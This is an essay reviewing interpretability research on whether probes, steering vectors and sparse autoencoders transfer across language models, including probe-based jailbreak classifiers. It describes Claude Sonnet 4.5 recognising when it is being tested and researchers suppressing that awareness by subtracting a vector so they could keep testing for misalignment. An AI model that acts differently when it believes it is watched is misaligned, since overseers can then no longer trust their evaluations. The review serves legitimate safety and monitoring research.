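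For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), researchers at Anthropic estimated the saving on Gemma 3 27B. By their count, a probe on all 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers per layer, has about 188,000 weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 377,000 operations in total. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. (Kumar's Gemma 3 27B had 62 layers, which would raise the probe's cost by about a third and leave the conclusion unchanged.)

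The probe takes little compute because it only multiplies each weight by a particular number in a particular layer, but this also ties it to one model. It can't produce a score on a model with a different width or depth, and on a separately trained model of the same shape the score would mean little. A text classifier can score any model's output, although a new model may write in ways that were not in the classifier's training data. A developer who uses the probe to save compute therefore has to retrain it for each new model or fit a map from the old model to the new one.

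The method for training probes carries over between models. In Anthropic's tests, the probes were about as robust as fine-tuned text classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worked best when the researchers smoothed the scores across neighbouring tokens and gave some tokens more weight in training, and they performed worse with fewer layers. The all-layer probe that Wu and Wei used on open models follows this approach.

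The threshold does not carry over between models because their activations differ in scale. The Anthropic researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. After retraining the probe, a developer has to find the score that produces that rate again.

Steering follows the same pattern. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment. The tests found none, but the model was also much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting this difference from the model's activations seemed to stop it from treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could resume testing for misalignment.

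Subtracting the test-awareness vector from Claude used the same method that Arditi and colleagues applied to refusal, but the vector was new. A vector from an earlier Claude might have been of little use, even with a perfect map between the two models' activations, because the earlier models were much worse at recognising tests. Some findings can't carry over because the behaviour they describe has only just appeared. The checks also have to be repeated for each model, because subtracting a vector that contains something besides test awareness could create misbehaviour instead of revealing it.

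### One dictionary for several models

Sparse autoencoders take the most work to redo for a new model, because researchers have to train a dictionary and then describe its features. The public Gemma Scope collection contains millions of features that need automated descriptions. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid repeating this work by training one dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families.

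Each model has its own encoder and decoder around the shared dictionary. During training, all four models process the same passage, and each encoder scores every feature. Ognev and colleagues rescale the scores so that a model with large activations can't dominate, add them up, and keep the features with the highest totals. The decoders then rebuild each model's activation from its own scores and from those of the other three. In half the training steps, the researchers choose features using only one randomly selected model's scores, so that the dictionary can be used when only that model is running.

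The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. When Ognev and colleagues put the rebuilt activations back into the models, the shared dictionary shifted the next-token predictions about 20% more than the separate SAEs did, and about two thirds more in Qwen. These losses are modest given that researchers have to label only one dictionary instead of four.

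It is less clear how much the models share beyond what joint training imposed. A feature's activity was 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as when SAEs were trained separately and matched afterwards, as Lan and colleagues did. But joint training rewards a feature in one model for helping to reconstruct another model's activations, and Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement may come from this. The feature descriptions are better evidence that the models share features, because the training did not reward shared meaning. A single description for each shared feature scored about as well as descriptions written for separate SAEs, although this comparison excluded descriptions that failed a clarity test.

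Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached new models, including post-trained ones, by training only a new encoder and decoder. They report reconstruction close to that of a dedicated SAE, and they kept using the old feature descriptions.

### One adapter pair per model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a shared space that several kinds of tool can use. Each model gets one linear map into this 3,072-dimensional space and another back out, with small networks in between that all the models share. The researchers trained the maps and networks together on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, so that the same text lands near the same point whichever model processes it.

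They then froze everything and added OLMo-2-7B. They trained its two maps on unlabelled text, using the average position of the four original models as the target. About 10,000 text positions were enough to match an OLMo activation to the same text in another model more than 99% of the time, from a pool of 3,600 candidates.

#### Probes in the shared space

For each of nine properties, Kim and colleagues trained one probe on the four original models together and applied it to OLMo unchanged. These shared probes had an average AUROC of 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo. Probes trained separately on each original model averaged 0.963.

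Several of the nine tests were easy. For toxicity, the positive examples were toxic online comments and the negative ones were news articles, so a probe could reach its AUROC of nearly 1 by recognising news. In the four harder tests, both classes came from the same dataset. OLMo scored within or above the range of the original models on refusal, sentiment and emotion, but on social bias it scored 0.853, against 0.956 to 0.988 for the others. Kim and colleagues report no score for a probe trained on OLMo's own activations, so the drop could come from the maps or from OLMo itself.

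#### What an overlap of 0.6 means

They also trained a single SAE on the shared space, with 32 of its 32,768 features active at a time. They compared pairs of models on the same text using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared features divided by the number active in either model. The overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of original models, and between 0.60 and 0.61 for pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE.

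An overlap of 0.6 means that two models share 24 of their 32 active features. By chance they would almost never share even one. The other eight features in each model differ, so an explanation that lists the active features for one model would be about a quarter wrong for the other.

The absence of a gap for OLMo is weaker evidence of natural similarity than it looks. OLMo's linear map was trained to send its activations to the average of the other four models, and an SAE given similar inputs will pick similar features. The result shows that the map can recover that average on new text, but not that an SAE trained on OLMo alone would have found the same features.

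The shared SAE also raises next-token loss more than Ognev and colleagues' results suggest. The table gives the increase when Kim and colleagues replaced a model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Shared SAE | Model's own SAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.268 | 0.090 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.349 | 0.061 | 5.7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 3.6 |
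| Falcon3-3B | 0.189 | 0.082 | 2.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.128 | 3.1 |

Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94% to 99% of the usefulness of each model's own SAE. On their scale, 0% is the result of replacing the activation with zeros, which raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7. Almost any reconstruction would score highly against such a poor baseline.

#### The models that did not fit

Before training, Kim and colleagues screened nine candidate models by fitting a linear map between each one and Llama-3.2-3B. Four passed, matching the right text at least 98.6% of the time. The other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) matched it at most 4.7% of the time, and the same five failed when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference. So the interface is universal only among models that already line up well, and the results for OLMo are not evidence that it works for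 other models.

Gemma's apparent incompatibility with other models seems to depend on how researchers handle its activations, so it is not good evidence that Gemma has a different internal structure. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into a larger Gemma 3 model with little loss. In the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, features selected using the other models' activations explained 78% of the variance in Gemma's activations, a higher share than for any other model. An earlier shared-dictionary method they tested for comparison explained only 25% for Gemma, even when the features were selected using Gemma's own activations.

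#### A describer built for another model

Kim and colleagues also reused a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written description. It had been trained for Qwen2.5-7B, so they first translated other models' activations into Qwen's coordinates. A simple classifier then used the description to predict which of the nine sets of test texts the input came from. Its accuracy was 95% on Qwen's own activations, 88% to 94% on the four original models, and 85% on OLMo.

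Almost all of OLMo's loss was in one category, sentiment. The classifier recognised only 6% of the sentiment examples from their descriptions, although the shared probe detected sentiment in the same OLMo states with an AUROC of 0.97. The information was therefore in the shared space but was lost somewhere between there and the written description. An average over the nine properties would have hidden this failure, so a developer who reused the describer on a new model would have to check each property separately.

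In a last experiment, Kim and colleagues translated one model's activation at the final token into another model's coordinates and had the second model continue from it. The next word matched the one the second model produced on its own 72% to 88% of the time, well above the rate at which the two models normally agree. When Qwen continued from a Llama activation, it still identified itself as Qwen. The second model had processed all the earlier tokens itself, which gave it an advantage. But the result fits the earlier contrast between truth and refusal, in which the content of a text transfers more easily than a particular model's response to it.

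### Sparse autoencoders against simpler baselines

A method that runs on every model may still not be useful. Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but learned little in the first half of the year, when they were improving how well the SAEs reconstructed activations without knowing what better reconstruction would allow them to do.

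They then compared SAEs with simpler methods on the same tasks. SAEs were good for generating hypotheses when researchers did not know what was happening inside a model, but they did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. *AxBench* found much the same ranking.

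These results matter for shared dictionaries, which are evaluated by explained variance and feature overlap. Nanda's team learned little from measures of this kind. A shared dictionary reduces the compute that SAEs need, but a probe for a known concept needs even less and usually works better.

The argument for sharing SAEs across models depends on their usefulness for discovery, but a frozen dictionary can only contain features of the models it was trained on. If a new model represents something its predecessors did not, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done with evaluation awareness, the old dictionary may have no feature for it, and the information would end up in the reconstruction error. Researchers looking for surprises in a new model may therefore still need to train a new SAE, or at least examine the old one's reconstruction error.

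### Whether pragmatic work adds up to knowledge

In two blog posts in December 2025, Nanda's team drew a broader lesson from the SAE results. They had previously aimed for a nearly complete account of how a network computes its outputs. They now start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and look for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. In Nanda's example, the goal is to make future models believe that they are not being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

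Nanda's first reason is that researchers fool themselves easily, and an objective test catches many of their mistakes. His second is that a true result can be useless, so the test has to be connected to something important. He argues that in the Sonnet case, the long effort to reverse-engineer networks contributed nothing, and subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another was enough.

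In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, Yogesh objects that this approach mixes two measures of success: whether researchers learned something about how a model works, and whether a chosen number improved. Work with a model's internals is slower than prompting, but under the pragmatic approach both are judged by whether the number improves. Yogesh argues that over time, the projects that survive will be those that beat the baseline, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. Yogesh would rather researchers committed either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

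Yogesh's main example is the natural-language autoencoder. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that it could describe things that are not in the activation, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation produced a given description. Yogesh concludes that the tool may fail both as an explanation, because it describes no mechanism, and as a monitor, because it might invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. The sentiment failure in OLMo makes the practical concern more concrete, since the written descriptions lost sentiment information that a plain probe could read. But it is one example, and Yogesh does not show that useful lines of research have ended because they lost to a baseline.

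Nanda had partly answered this in December, when he said that curiosity-driven research can be very powerful and that his team still does it, for instance by reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3. But after about two weeks, the researchers look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they change the approach or the problem.

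How good that answer is depends on what counts as a task. If only safety benchmarks count, a real discovery about a model could fail because it has no immediate use. If predictions also count, such as what will happen when someone removes a particular direction, the test measures understanding directly and Yogesh's two scoreboards partly merge. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding similarly, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

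Two weeks is still a short time for an idea that needs better tools before it can be tested. Sharkey and colleagues accept that researchers should compare interpretability methods with other approaches, and note that some critics accuse the field of judging its tools by its own, more lenient standards. But they argue that a method that comes close to a baseline may be worth continuing because it could surpass the baseline with further progress. The SAE episode does not settle whether they are right. Nanda's team dropped SAEs as a default tool but kept a use for them in discovery, which is some evidence that exploratory uses can continue under the new standards.

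### What each position predicts about replication

Neither Nanda nor Yogesh makes an explicit prediction about replication, but their positions imply different ones.

On the pragmatic view, simple recipes should keep working as models change. A developer should be able to subtract means or train a probe on next year's model and get something useful, though last year's vector may fail. Rankings of methods should also be fairly stable, because otherwise a win on a proxy task today would be weak evidence about the future systems that the proxy stands for. But function vectors fail in some models, and Da Silva and colleagues could not explain why, so these expectations may not always hold.

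If Yogesh is right, failures like these should become common, because researchers who select methods by their scores will not know why the methods worked, and so will not know when they will stop working. Research aimed at understanding should be better at predicting what a new model will contain, but so far it has rarely succeeded. Researchers usually still have to search each new model for the best layer and strength.

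The clearest forecasts so far are Wu and Wei's curves for probe error, which came from metric-driven work and were made without a theory of how models represent truth or harm. The curves are evidence against the claim that such work produces nothing lasting, although they describe how well probes work without explaining why.

A fairer test would have both sides write down their predictions before the next open model is released. They could name the layer where refusal is easiest to steer, say whether removing the refusal direction will reduce or increase refusals, and list the features a shared dictionary will fail to cover. Someone could then apply the methods to the model and check the predictions.
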